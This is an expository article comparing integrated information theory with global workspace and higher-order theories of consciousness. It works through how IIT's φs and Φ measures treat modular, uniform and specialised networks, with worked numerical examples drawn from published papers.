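# Integrated information and modular workspace architectures: the trade-offs, and whether one system can have both

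## What the theories ask of an architecture

Integrated information theory (IIT) and global workspace theory are two of the most influential scientific theories of consciousness. IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, identifies consciousness with the causal power that a physical system has over itself as an undivided whole. Global workspace theory, which the cognitive scientist Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, describes a mind with many specialised parts that work unconsciously and in parallel, and a shared channel of small capacity that passes selected information to all of them. Higher-order theories, another family, require a system to have parts that represent the states of other parts.

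These requirements seem to conflict within a single system. A system scores high on IIT's measure of integration when every way of dividing it would destroy much of the parts' effect on one another. A workspace design divides the work among parts and joins them through a narrow channel, and cutting that channel would seem to destroy little of this effect.

The theories also make different kinds of claim. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison table drawn up by proponents of five theories. The table lists functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in processing, as the underlying commitment of workspace and higher-order theories. It lists IIT's "key computational feature" as "None", because in IIT an experience is a causal structure, not a computation. So a workspace theorist specifies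 what the parts must do, while an IIT theorist specifies how they must act on one another. These requirements could conflict, but they don't have to.

### Integrated information theory

IIT's proponents start by looking for properties that every conceivable experience has, then ask what a physical system would need in order to account for them. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the current version, lists five such properties besides the fact that experience exists: an experience exists for the one who has it, and it is specific, unitary, definite and structured. Unity, definiteness and structure matter most for architecture.

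Integrated information theory analyzes a system's causal power. It defines a system as a set of units, each in some state such as on or off, together with a table of the probability that any present state of the whole leads to any next state. These probabilities must come from setting the units to a state and seeing what follows, not just from watching what the system happens to do. Only the power that the units have over each other counts, so the analysis holds everything outside the system fixed as background.

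In IIT, a system is unified only to the extent that it holds together at its weakest point. Given its present state, a system makes some past states more likely as causes and some next states more likely as effects, and the analyst identifies the cause and the effect that the system specifies most strongly. The analyst then divides the units into parts, severs influences between the parts, and calculates how much less strongly the system specifies that cause and effect. After repeating this for every permitted division, the analyst selects the one that makes the least difference relative to the most that a division of that shape could make. The loss across that division is the system integrated information, written φs and pronounced "small phi".

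A fault line is a set of weak connections along which a system can be divided with little loss. One-way connections also form a fault line. If part A drives part B but B does not affect A, severing B's influence on A changes nothing, so φs is zero. A purely feed-forward network, in which signals never return to where they came from, therefore has a φs of zero, however complex its behaviour.

A positive φs is not enough to make a system conscious according to IIT, because many overlapping sets of units in any network will have one. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the set with the highest φs among overlapping candidates counts, and that set is called a complex. Albantakis and colleagues give a small case with three interacting units. All three together have a φs of 0.13, two of them taken as a pair have 0.17, and one member of the pair taken alone has 0.06, so the pair is the complex.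 The remaining unit interacts with the pair, and the three together are integrated, but the trio does not count as an entity because the pair is harder to divide. For a large system to count as a single complex, its φs must be higher than that of any of its parts, which is a severe demand on anyone designing one.

(The figures are in ibits, IIT 4.0's unit of intrinsic information. An ibit differs from the ordinary bit of Shannon's information theory because the measure also takes into account how far the system concentrates its power on one particular state. A bigger system can raise the probability of a state further above chance, but it also has more states over which to spread its effects, so adding units does not automatically raise the score.)

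φs determines whether a set of units is one system, while structured information, or Φ ("big phi"), measures how much structure that system has. Calculating Φ involves examining every subset of the units in the complex. A subset that has its own irreducible cause and effect within the complex is a distinction. When the causes or effects of several distinctions fall on the same units in the same state, there is a relation between them. Φ is the sum of the integrated information of all the distinctions and relations. IIT identifies the quality of an experience with the structure these form, and its quantity with Φ.

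φs and Φ can change separately. Albantakis and colleagues computed a complex of five units with a φs of 1.1 ibits, 21 of the 31 possible distinctions, 4,760 relations, and a Φ of 10.79. When they switched one unit from on to off, the number of distinctions and φs hardly changed, but the number of relations rose considerably and Φ increased. When they instead disabled the same unit, fixing it permanently in the off position, the complex shrank to four units and Φ fell to 3.31. An inactive unit therefore still contributes to the complex if it could have fired, but not if it is disabled, even though a recording of activity would look the same in both cases. In IIT, both the wiring and the state matter, so counting active neurons can't replace analysing the two together.

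Such exact results exist only for toy networks. The numbers of candidate systems, divisions and subsets grow so fast as units are added that nobody can carry out the full analysis on a brain or a realistic machine.

### Figures from different versions do not compare

IIT has gone through four main versions, and the meaning of Φ has changed. In Tononi's 2004 version, Φ depended only on the system's wiring, not on its current state. It was the information that two parts of the system could pass to each other across its weakest division when each part in turn was driven with random activity. The 2008 version defined Φ for the system's current state and based it only on causes. The 2014 version included both causes and effects and used a different measure of the distance between probability distributions. Its Φ measured how much a cut changed the system's whole set of distinctions, then called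 concepts.

IIT 4.0, published in a journal in 2023, changed the measure of difference again and separated finding the complex from measuring its structure. It uses φs to find the complex before any analysis of structure, and reserves Φ for the sum over the structure, including relations. The Φ of 2014 is therefore closer in role to today's φs than to today's Φ, though it equals neither. A Φ value of 2 means something different in papers from 2004, 2014 and 2023. Comparisons between networks are sound only within one version, and even the ranking of two networks may change between versions.

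Modularity gives a more specific reason for care, because how sharply φs registers a boundary between modules depends partly on how the theorists chose to define the weakest cut. Albantakis and colleagues say they scale the loss across each division so that the search finds fault lines rather than just splitting off single units.

### The global workspace

Baars began from the puzzle that the nervous system does an enormous amount of work in parallel, mostly unconsciously, yet the conscious stream is serial and can hold very little. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, trace his answer to early artificial intelligence, where a "global workspace" was a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs could cooperate on a problem. In Baars's theory, the specialists are unconscious processes for tasks such as recognising faces, recalling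 words and planning movements. They compete for access to the workspace. The winner's content is broadcast to all the others, and this broadcast corresponds to conscious experience. Baars and his co-authors compare it to a fire alarm, which has to reach everyone because nobody can know beforehand who will need to respond.

Ten years later, Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) proposed a neuronal version in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. They divided the brain into two computational spaces. One contains five kinds of specialised processor (perceptual, motor, memory, evaluative and attentional), with mostly local or medium-range connections. The other is the workspace, a population of neurons with long axons that reach across the cortex. These neurons are spread among the brain's areas in varying proportions and are especially common in parts of the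 prefrontal and parietal cortex. They send signals back down to the processors, amplifying some and suppressing others, and so control what enters the workspace.

A simulation of the Stroop task shows how a workspace and specialised pathways can divide the work. In this task a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour and has to name the ink. Dehaene and colleagues gave their network four units for words, four for ink colours and four for spoken responses. They made the path from word to response stronger than the path from colour to response, since people read words more often than they name colours. The network could name a colour with no word present, or read a word in conflicting ink, without using the workspace. When the task changed to naming the ink and ignoring the word, the network at first kept reading the word. The errors raised a vigilance signal, and the workspace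 units began to shift between patterns of activity. After a search of about 30 trials, the network settled on a pattern that boosted the colour units and suppressed the word units. The workspace had temporarily combined the specialised pathways without changing them.

Information enters the workspace abruptly, in a process that workspace theorists call ignition. *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020) describes ignition as the sudden activation of one subset of workspace neurons while the rest are inhibited. In the simulations it reviews, a stimulus first sends a fast wave of activity up through the hierarchy. Slower feedback then amplifies the wave's inputs. If the wave was strong enough to begin with, the whole network enters a self-sustaining state; otherwise the activity fades. The active pattern suppresses its rivals,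 so the workspace can hold only one pattern at a time. *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, a set of lecture slides by Dehaene (2026), illustrates this limit with the attentional blink, in which people often fail to see a second brief stimulus that arrives while the first is still igniting the workspace.

The channel can hold only a little at one moment, but ignition requires the tissue that carries it to be densely and reciprocally wired, or activity would not reverberate. The word "bottleneck" tends to hide this requirement. In the same slides, Dehaene cites tracer studies in macaques that found a core of frontal, parietal and temporal areas with 92% of the possible connections among them. This density does not establish a high φs, which also depends on what the units compute and how specific their effects are. Still, it means that the centre of a workspace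 need not be the weak link that the picture of modules and a channel suggests.

Any comparison between IIT and workspace theory is uneven, because IIT defines a number, though one that is hard to compute, while workspace theory gives a description that different readers can apply differently. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, observes that workspace theory has no formal test for whether an arbitrary system contains a workspace, or for what exactly counts as a broadcast. The point is fair, although Albantakis is one of IIT's main developers and not a neutral party.

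### Higher-order monitors

According to higher-order theories, a visual state, such as one that represents a red patch on the left, is not conscious until another part of the system represents it. Theorists call the visual state first-order and the representation of it higher-order. The part that does the representing can be called a higher-order monitor.

The theories differ over how much the monitor has to contain. In Mudrik and colleagues' table, some versions need only a "lean" monitor that registers how precise or reliable the first-order signal is, and so whether it reflects something real or just noise. Others require the monitor to represent the full content again, including redness and position. Monitoring can also be automatic, without deliberate thought about one's own mind.

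Workspace theorists also describe monitors, but give them a different role. Dehaene treats global availability and self-monitoring as separate levels. In self-monitoring, a system learns, for instance, how likely its own computations are to be correct. Baars and colleagues describe unconscious specialists that monitor the workspace and interrupt when something is wrong. A snake detector, for example, might interrupt when what looks like the shadow of a branch contains a snake. Such a detector responds to contents that are already conscious, whereas the monitor in a higher-order theory helps make contents conscious.

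The architecture needs at least two levels and a path from the lower to the upper. Representing another part's state does not by itself require a path back. The lack of one is a problem under IIT, because a monitor that only reads has a one-way connection to what it monitors and so cannot belong to the same complex. A monitor that also adjusts the states it represents avoids this particular problem.

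### Three meanings of "module"

Much of the apparent conflict turns on the word "module", which has at least three meanings in this literature.

A functional module is a part identified by the specialised job it does. Baars's specialists are modules of this kind, and *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* notes that they are computational rather than anatomical, since Baars did not tie them to particular pieces of brain. The term describes a part's function but leaves open how strongly the part interacts with its neighbours.

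A part of a system is encapsulated if its processing has no access to most of the information held elsewhere in the system. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this central to his account of modules in 1983, and visual illusions are the standard illustration. Someone can measure two lines, find them equal, and still see one as longer, because the measurement does not reach the process that produces the appearance. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* describes the subsystems of workspace theory as encapsulated in this way, exchanging information only along fixed or learned pathways. Dehaene gives the example of a car's fuel light. A driver who notices the light can change route, work out the cost of a full tank or mention it to a passenger. The car has the same information in one circuit, but its other programs may not use it. Dehaene writes that consciousness evolved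 to "break this modularity", by which he means that the broadcast ends the encapsulation of the subsystems, though they remain specialized.

A causal module is a part of a system whose units affect one another strongly and the rest of the system weakly, whatever the part's purpose. For example, two identical kettles in different kitchens are separate causal modules with the same function.

A tent pole is a module in the first sense, which is functional, but not in the last, which is causal. Its one job is to push up, while each guy rope's is to pull down and outwards. But if one rope is shortened, the pole leans, the opposite ropes tighten, and the canvas changes shape, which alters the pull on everything else. A torch hanging from the pole is close to being a module in both senses, because switching it on does nothing to the ropes.

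The cortex may contain something similar. Mashour and colleagues, who are proponents of the theory, write that the hub areas of the workspace each have their own function and pattern of connections, yet exchange information so extensively and quickly that whatever is available to one soon becomes available to the others.

Encapsulation is somewhere between the other two. A part that took no input would have only outgoing connections, so under IIT the system would not be integrated across that part's boundary. But real encapsulation is a matter of degree, and a part can be closed to most kinds of information while interacting strongly through its few channels.

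When IIT's proponents argue that modularity lowers phi, they mean causal modules, which are strongly connected groups with weak links between them. Cutting the weak links makes little difference to the system, so φs for the whole is low, and by the exclusion postulate the separate groups are the complexes. Each group may still have a fairly high φs, but Φ is lower because a small complex has few subsets and so can have few distinctions and relations.

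The argument does not apply to specialisation. Albantakis and colleagues want specialised units, because if many different causes lead to the same state, the state no longer identifies any one of them, and this loss of specificity keeps complexes small. Mudrik and colleagues' table lists a dense lattice of specialised units as the neural feature to look for under IIT. It is harder to say whether a workspace must have causal modules as well as functional ones. As Albantakis notes, one can read workspace theory as a claim about function alone or as a constraint on the wiring.

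## How integrated information is calculated across module boundaries

IIT's claim that causal modules lower φs follows from arithmetic, so one can trace where a boundary between modules enters the calculation. Albantakis and colleagues set out the calculation for IIT 4.0. A revision published in April 2026 adds a condition that can change the result for modules.

### Intrinsic information

The analysis starts from the system's table of probabilities for each next state. IIT assumes that units do not affect one another within a single time step, so the probability of the whole system's next state is the product of the probabilities for the separate units. A few unreliable units therefore make every next state of the system improbable.

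For each possible next state, the analyst calculates the intrinsic effect information:

p(next | now) × log₂ [ p(next | now) / p(next) ]

The first factor, selectivity, is the probability of a next state given the present one. The logarithm, informativeness, compares that probability with chance, which is the next state's average probability over all present states, weighted equally. The effect that the system specifies is the next state with the highest product of the two. The cause is found the same way in reverse. Informativeness is then how much a past state raises the probability of the present one, and selectivity is the probability that this past state, rather than some other, led to the present one.

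Informativeness adds across units, while selectivity multiplies. Four units that each reach their next state with certainty specify 4 ibits if all 16 states are equally likely by chance. If each unit instead reaches its next state with probability 0.8, four units specify 1.11 ibits and ten specify 0.73.

### Choosing the cut

The analyst next divides the units into two or more parts and, for each part, cuts its inputs from the rest, its outputs to the rest, or both. Cutting a connection means replacing its signal with noise, by averaging the receiving unit's response over all states of the severed inputs. The loss on the effect side has the same form as before, with the cut system in place of chance:

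φe = p(effect | now) × log₂ [ p(effect | now) / p_cut(effect | now) ]

A negative value counts as zero. The analyst also calculates a loss φc on the cause side, and the loss for that cut is the smaller of the two.

A cut that severs few connections usually causes a small loss wherever it falls, so raw losses are a poor guide to where a system is weakest. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) proved that the largest loss a cut can cause equals the number of potential connections it severs, and IIT 4.0 divides each cut's loss by that number before comparing cuts. In a system of eight units, separating one unit from the other seven in both directions severs 14 potential connections, and separating two halves of four severs 32. Suppose the first cut causes a loss of 1.4 ibits and the second a loss of 2.4. The ratios are 0.1 and 0.075, so the cut between the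 halves is the minimum partition.

The ratio only determines which cut is chosen. φs is the unnormalised loss across that cut, 2.4 ibits in this case, even though another cut would have a smaller unnormalised loss. A boundary between two large modules therefore affects φs in two ways. The cut tends to fall there, because the loss is small relative to the number of possible connections across it, and that loss then becomes φs.

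The divisor is a convention, and changing it can change which cut it selects. Balduzzi and Tononi's *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (2008) used the capacity of the smallest part multiplied by the number of other parts, which would be 1 and 4 for the two cuts above. If the integrated information across the cut between the halves were 4 ibits rather than 2.4, the 2008 divisor would still select that cut, while the current one would select the cut that separates the single unit.

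The search for complexes repeats this work for every subset of units. After finding the first complex, the analyst keeps its units only as background and searches the remaining units for the next one, until none are left. Finding the minimum partition of just one candidate with n units takes on the order of n! steps, according to *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026). For 20 units, that is about 2.4 × 10^18 steps.

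### What one connection is worth

Suppose unit B copies unit A and matches A's state with probability p. If noise replaces the signal from A, B is on or off with equal probability. The loss, in ibits, is p × log₂(p / 0.5). This is about 0.95 for a reliable connection with p = 0.98, about 0.08 for a weak one with p = 0.55, and zero at p = 0.5, where B's state doesn't depend on A's.

This is the loss at one connection, not the φs of a system. B does not affect A here, so A and B together have a φs of zero. If A also copies B with the same reliability and both are on, the effect has probability p². One-way and two-way cuts then tie after normalisation, and IIT breaks ties by taking the larger loss. φs is therefore 2p² × log₂(2p), which is 1.86 ibits at p = 0.98 and 0.08 at p = 0.55.

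The same contrast explains why a system made of causal modules has low φs. If connections inside each module are like the reliable one and those between modules are like the weak one, the minimum partition runs between the modules, and cutting there has little effect. Any cut within a single module has a larger effect, so under exclusion the modules are the complexes. Exact calculations on small networks with fault lines support this.

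Whether adding more links between the modules helps depends on why the links are weak. They may be weak because the receiving units are noisy and have no other input. In that case, cutting one link with p = 0.55 removes 0.076 ibits, and cutting two that feed different units removes 0.083, but cutting four removes only 0.050. Each extra noisy unit makes the state of the whole less probable, and the selectivity factor shrinks faster than the informativeness grows.

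Alternatively, the receiving units may be reliable because their own module mostly determines what they do. Take ten units in two modules of five. Each unit reaches its next state with probability 0.98, which falls to 0.95 if noise replaces its inputs from the other module. Cutting those inputs to one unit loses 0.04 ibits, but cutting them to all ten loses 0.37, because reliable units barely dilute one another. Weak influences can therefore add up if there are enough of them, but the whole system's φs must still exceed that of each module. A module whose weakest cut reduces just one unit's probability to 0.5 has a φs of about 0.88.

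A narrow connection between modules can still be a strong one. If a unit turns on exactly when an odd number of its inputs are on, replacing any one input with noise makes its next state equally likely to be on or off. A single wire between two modules can therefore contribute a full ibit. A boundary is a fault line when the connections across it have little effect, and the number of wires is only a rough guide to that effect.

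### States with too many causes

Like modularity, convergence could lower φs in a workspace design. When many parts send signals to a few shared units, many different past states may lead to the same present one, which IIT calls degeneracy.

Marshall and colleagues show the effect in a network of four connected deterministic units, each with a different rule. The network specifies 4 ibits on both the cause and the effect side. They then gave unit D the same rule as unit A. Two past states could now lead to the present one, so selectivity fell from 1 to 0.5. The chance probability of the present state rose from 1/16 to 1/8, which reduced informativeness from 4 to 3. Cause information therefore fell to 1.5 ibits, and effect information fell to 3. Noise had a similar effect. When they restored D's rule but made the unit follow it only 60% of the time, both figures fell to 1.95. These values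 measure intrinsic information before any cut, but a system that specifies little information can lose only a little when it is cut.

A bottleneck can produce a more extreme version, as with a shared unit that turns on if any of four specialist units is on. When the shared unit is on, 15 of the 16 input patterns could have caused it, and it specifies about 0.006 ibits about any one of those patterns. When it is off, only one pattern fits, and it specifies 4 ibits. The penalty therefore applies to redundant convergence, where different inputs have the same result, and it depends on the state. Broadcasting has the same problem if many modules respond identically to one signal, as units A and D did. Specialised recipients with different rules avoid it. Researchers have calculated integrated information exactly for some small networks with a bottleneck.

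### How high the numbers can go

*Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2023) shows that a system of N units cannot have a φs above N(N − 1), the largest number of connections that any cut can sever. The two units that copy each other can therefore reach 2 at most, and at p = 0.98 they come close.

Φ has a far higher ceiling than φs. In a system of N units, the distinctions can contribute at most (N²/2) × 2^N in total, and the bound on the relations grows like N² × 2^(2^N). This rapid growth with N is the main reason that breaking a system into modules lowers Φ so much in IIT. A complex of 40 units has about 1.1 trillion subsets that might specify a distinction. Four separate complexes of ten units have 4,092 in total, and the ceiling on φs falls from 1,560 for the whole to 90 for each part.

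No system reaches the upper bound on Φ. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved that if a group of units achieves its maximum over a set of targets, no subgroup of it and no larger group containing it can achieve its own maximum over an overlapping set. In the extreme case, where every unit copies itself perfectly, each unit has a value of 1, the maximum for a single unit, and every larger group has a value of zero because its parts account for everything it does.

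They found that relations contribute most when each distinction spans many units and distinctions of the same size have the same integrated information. Dense, grid-like wiring is more likely to meet these conditions than random wiring, which lacks the necessary symmetry. They conjecture that such lattices form large complexes with enormous Φ. Their bounds do not establish this, because the bounds apply whether or not the system is a complex, and their calculations only cover systems of up to about a dozen units.

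By contrast, Mayeux (2026) proved in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* that some ring networks are complexes as a whole, and the proof assistant Lean checked every step. Each unit in the ring reads only itself and the next two units, and turns on when an odd number of the three are on. If the ring has eight or more units and its size is not a multiple of three, the whole has a φs above 4 and every smaller part has less than 4, so the whole ring is a complex. When all units are on, Φ is at least 2.6 × 10^7 for 20 units and 1.8 × 10^46 for 40. Mayeux had expected Φ to grow even faster, but the irreducible groups are all unbroken arcs of the ring, and there are relatively few of these.

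A large complex with a large Φ therefore does not need dense wiring. The ring is sparse, but every unit follows the same rule and there are no boundaries between modules. It does not directly support the case for a workspace design, and Mayeux ruled out networks built around a hub while choosing the ring.

### A revision that penalises certainty

All of these high scores depend on units that behave predictably. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) revise the measure in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, where they argue that a system whose next state is certain has no alternatives, so it cannot make a difference to itself. They add a quantity they call intrinsic differentiation, −log₂ of the probability of the specified state, and cap φs at that value. For a single unit that keeps its state with probability p, φs becomes the smaller of p × log₂(2p) and −log₂ p. It peaks at 0.427 when p is 0.744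 and falls to zero when p is 1.

*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) points out that a deterministic system can be highly sensitive to cuts and still have zero differentiation. Mayeux's ring is such a system, and its φs under the revised formula is zero unless its units are noisy or the relevant units are larger than the ones in the model. The revised formula can also reverse rankings. The two units that copy each other with reliability 0.98 drop from 1.86 ibits to 0.06, while the pair with reliability 0.55 stays at 0.08 and now scores higher.

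The revision can reverse the result for modules. In the example with two modules of five units, cutting the modules apart loses 0.37 ibits. Under the 2023 formula, each module's φs is higher than that, so the modules are the complexes. Under the revision, the φs of a set of units cannot exceed the set's differentiation, which is 0.15 for a module of five units at p = 0.98 and 0.29 for all ten. If the cause side gives the same result, the ten units together have the higher φs and form a single complex, although the links between the modules are as weak as before.

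This reversal occurs only when the units are nearly deterministic and the modules influence each other enough to exceed the cap. If the units are noisier, or the modules have almost no influence on each other, the original argument still holds. Mayner and colleagues also reanalysed a six-unit network that forms one complex when its units are fairly reliable and splits into pairs when they are noisy. The new cap has no effect at the noise level where the split occurs.

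### Modules as single units of a larger complex

So far the units have been fixed, but IIT also requires a search over grains, in which a group of small units, perhaps over several time steps, may count as one larger unit. If a whole module could count as one unit, a modular system might still be a single complex.

*Intrinsic units* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for counting a group of units as a single larger unit. The group must have a higher φs than any system that could be built from its members, a condition the paper calls being "maximally irreducible within". It does not have to score higher than larger systems that contain it. The large unit can have only two states, and the analyst maps the group's detailed states to those two using the rule that maximises φs for the larger system. Without the first condition, one could bundle unrelated units together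 and create integration from nothing. In one of the paper's examples, two barely connected units have a φs of 0.005 as a pair, while each has 0.024 alone, so the pair cannot count as a unit.

Groups that meet the condition can raise φs a great deal. The table lists three networks for which Marshall and colleagues calculated φs at both levels. They tried only one rule for assigning states in the second and third networks, so higher values may be possible for those two.

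| Network | Highest φs with small units | φs with large units |
|---|---|---|
| Two units treated as one | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| Four units treated as two pairs | 0.044 | 1.004 |
| Eight units treated as two groups of four | 0.135 | 1.118 |

The network of eight is the closest to a system of functional modules. The units within each group of four have different functions. Two of them roughly copy a signal from the other group, and a third turns on if either of those two is on. The third unit's state over two time steps determines the state of the whole group, and everything else is internal to the group. When each group is treated as a single unit, the two behave almost like units that copy each other.

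However, the groups in these examples are not the kind of causal modules that create fault lines. Influence is stronger between the groups in the network of four, where a unit's chance of turning on rises by 0.8 if both members of the other pair are on and by 0.1 if its own partner is on. In the network of eight, breaking a connection between groups also does more damage than breaking one inside them. If large units influence each other as weakly as the unit with p = 0.55 influences its neighbour, cutting between them still does little damage. Changing the grain therefore helps when groups do specialised jobs and communicate reliably, but not when they are nearly isolated.

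Exclusion also applies across grains, so the larger system must have a higher φs than each module has when analysed in terms of its own small units. A module must therefore be integrated enough to count as one unit, but not so integrated that it is a complex in its own right. Even if the larger system meets these conditions, its Φ is reduced because the internal structure of a large unit contributes nothing to the experience. If 40 small units form four large ones, the complex has at most 15 distinctions and a φs of at most 12. According to IIT, it would be one conscious system with a very simple experience.

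The 2026 revision also weakens the smallest example. Mayner and colleagues recalculated the network of two units and found that the single large unit has the higher φs only when the noise setting is above 0.096. The original example used 0.05, where the two small units now score higher. Marshall and colleagues conjecture that hierarchies of nested units may allow large systems to be complexes at all, but three small networks are weak evidence for that.

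### What follows from the formula and what does not

Some conclusions, including the 2023 formula's result for weakly linked modules, follow from a given version of IIT and a table of probabilities without any experiment. Anyone who accepts IIT's axioms and their translation into mathematics must also accept that result. The translation is less secure than the axioms, since adding one condition changed which set of units is selected in the example with two modules of five units each.

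No derivation can establish that φs or Φ tracks consciousness. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, point out that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. Researchers have measured only proxies, which are inspired by the theory but do not approximate Φ. Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a strong form of IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's quantities everywhere, from a weak form, which looks for measures that accompany consciousness in particular experiments. The best-known experimental support, from brain responses to magnetic pulses, fits the weak form as well as the strong form, and arguably fits workspace theory too. A proof that modules lower φs therefore bears on consciousness only if the strong form is true, or if experiments show that φs itself, and not just some measure of integration, rises and falls with consciousness.

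## Exact results for modular, uniform and specialised networks

Researchers have tested the claim that modularity lowers integrated information on networks small enough for exact calculation, usually with four to eight units. They compare modular networks, uniform networks, whose units all have the same wiring, and specialised networks, in which each unit has its own combination of inputs and outputs. The specialised networks have had the highest integrated information in each version of IIT, but only some of the comparisons isolate the effect of modularity.

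### Rearranging a fixed amount of wiring

Building on earlier work with Olaf Sporns, Tononi (2004, *An information integration theory of consciousness*) started with random connection weights among eight elements and adjusted them to maximise Φ. The optimised network reached 74 bits, which was possible because its elements took continuous values, so eight of them could carry far more than eight bits. Each element connected to a different subset of the others, with different weights, and could reach every other element directly or through intermediates.

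*An information integration theory of consciousness* describes two other networks with the same amount of connectivity, arranged differently. Spreading the connectivity evenly, so that all eight elements are alike, lowers Φ to 20 bits. Concentrating it in four independent modules produces four separate complexes of 20 bits each.

Both changes lower Φ because the 2004 version depends on how much one part's responses vary when the activity in another part is random. Weak links carry little information because the receiving part hardly responds. Strong but uniform links also carry little, because the receiving part responds in much the same way whatever the other part does.

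Tononi also modelled the cerebellum as a larger network of three modules, each with eight strongly interconnected elements. Each module formed a complex with a Φ of 20 bits, less than a third of that of the optimised network, which also had eight elements. Weak links between modules therefore can't fully explain the low Φ, and the wiring inside each module must also have been poor at integrating information. In other simulations, reciprocal connections joined small complexes into a large one with high Φ, so building a network from smaller groups does not in itself keep Φ low.

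Marshall and colleagues used the 2023 measure for a better controlled comparison. They built three networks of four noisy threshold units, each of which is more likely to turn on when more of its weighted input is on. Every unit connects to itself and to all the others, and the weights of its inputs add up to 1. The networks therefore have the same number of connections and the same total strength, and differ only in how that strength is distributed among the connections.

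| Network | Main weights | Connections severed by the weakest cut | φs (ibits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault line | 0.4 one way around a ring, 0.3 the other way | 8 | 0.339 |
| Two pairs | 0.4 within pairs, 0.15 between them | 8 | 0.148 |
| Three units and a loosely tied fourth | 0.3 among the three, 0.2 to and from the fourth | 3 | 0.063 |

Arranging the units in two pairs cut φs by more than half, even though each unit still took 30% of its input from the other pair. The amount of wiring did not change, which is good evidence that weak coupling between the parts caused the drop.

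The network with the loosely tied unit had the lowest φs, although its weights differ less than those in the network of two pairs. Its weakest cut severs only the three outputs of the fourth unit, whereas separating the pairs severs eight connections. The loss per connection is about 0.02 ibits in both networks, compared with 0.04 in the network without a fault line. φs therefore depends on how many connections the weakest cut severs as well as how weak they are, so a lower φs does not always mean a more modular network.

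### Dense networks of identical units

Connecting every unit to every other removes the boundaries between modules, but the network can still have little integrated information. In *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, Balduzzi and Tononi proved that some fully connected binary networks generate at most one bit on average under the 2008 measure, however many units they have. This limit applies when every unit also connects to itself and all units apply the same rule to the same inputs.

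The clearest example is a network in which each unit turns on if an odd number of units were on at the previous step. Changing any one unit changes the next state of every unit, so the units interact about as strongly as they can. But they all do the same thing at each step, so their shared state shows only whether the previous number of active units was odd or even, which is one bit of information whatever the network's size. A similar network of four units that follow a majority rule generates 0.79 bits.

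Balduzzi and Tononi also optimised a network of eight AND gates, which reached 3.75 bits in its best state. Six of the gates had two inputs each and two had none, for a total of 12 connections, compared with 64 in a fully connected network of that size. Under the current measure, which includes one-way cuts, the network as a whole would have a φs of zero because two of its gates have no inputs. Under the measure used at the time, however, the example shows that a sparse, varied network could score higher than any dense, uniform one.

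Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, repeated the comparison using the third version of IIT. Their uniform network of five OR gates, each connected to itself and the other four, formed a single complex with low Φ. The gates specified five identical concepts (the 2014 term for distinctions), and combining gates added no others because every gate did the same thing.

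The specialised network had five majority gates, each with three inputs and three outputs that differed from gate to gate. It also formed one complex, but 30 of the 31 possible groups of gates specified a concept, and Φ was high. It had 15 connections, compared with 25 in the uniform network.

Comparing OR gates with majority gates changes both the rule and the wiring, so it can't show how much each contributes. The 2008 limit applies to any rule that all the units share, which suggests that the wiring matters more. The majority gates also shared a rule and differed only in which gates they read and influenced, so specialisation in this sense does not require units of different types. The ring of identical units that Mayeux analysed is another example, because each unit reads a different set of three neighbours.

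The 2014 modular network had three pairs of gates, each with one COPY gate and one AND gate. Connections linked all six gates, directly or indirectly, and the whole network had a positive Φ. But each pair had a higher Φ than the whole, so the three pairs were the complexes, each with two concepts.

The 2008 paper found the same pattern in modules of four units, with 1.2 bits for each module and 0.7 for the whole. Its rules allowed complexes to overlap, so the whole still counted as a complex alongside its modules. Exclusion has ruled out such overlap since 2014. Someone could therefore accept that the modules are more integrated than the whole without accepting that the whole is not an entity at all.

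### A ring and a specialised lattice

The 2023 examples separate two things that modular networks lack: a complex that includes all the units, and a rich structure within it. Albantakis and colleagues compared six-unit networks, each with one unit on and five off. They again made each unit's input weights add up to 1, and set the noise so that a unit whose inputs all agree follows them with probability 0.98.

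The modular network had three strongly connected pairs with weak links between them. It split into those pairs, each with two or three distinctions and at most five relations.

In the ring, each unit copied the one before it. All six units formed a complex with a φs of 1.74 ibits. No smaller group had a higher φs, because removing any unit from a one-way ring leaves a chain, which has a φs of zero. But Φ was only 7.65, because each unit affects just one other. Two units together therefore do nothing beyond what each does alone, so only single units specify distinctions.

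The third network was a specialised lattice of six units with varied connections and overlapping inputs and outputs. It too formed a complex of all six units. It had 24 of the 63 possible distinctions, more than 600,000 relations and a Φ of 6,747 ibits, nearly 900 times that of the ring. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi proved a limit on how much distinctions can contribute, which is 1,152 ibits for six units, so most of this Φ must come from relations.

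A system can therefore avoid fault lines and still have very little structure. Joining modules into one loop would be a poor way to achieve a high Φ, since it would create a single complex with few distinctions. For a high Φ, the units also need overlapping connections, so that groups of them have effects that their members do not have separately.

"Lattice" can mislead here, because an ordinary grid with links only between neighbours has much less integrated information. Under the 2008 measure, a square grid of units that each compute an exclusive-or generates one bit for each unit along its side, so a grid of a million units generates only 1,000 bits. Cutting the grid in half affects only the units along the cut. The grid has no modules, but most of its units are far apart and interact only through intermediates. Balduzzi and Tononi suggested that longer connections would help by letting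 the interiors of the two halves interact directly.

Large complexes can also be fragile. When Albantakis and colleagues slightly modified the specialised lattice, a group of four units had a marginally higher φs than all six together. The four became the main complex and the other two formed a minor one, although to an outside observer the six units would still behave as an integrated whole. A small difference in φs was enough to exclude two units from the main complex, even without a clear division into modules.

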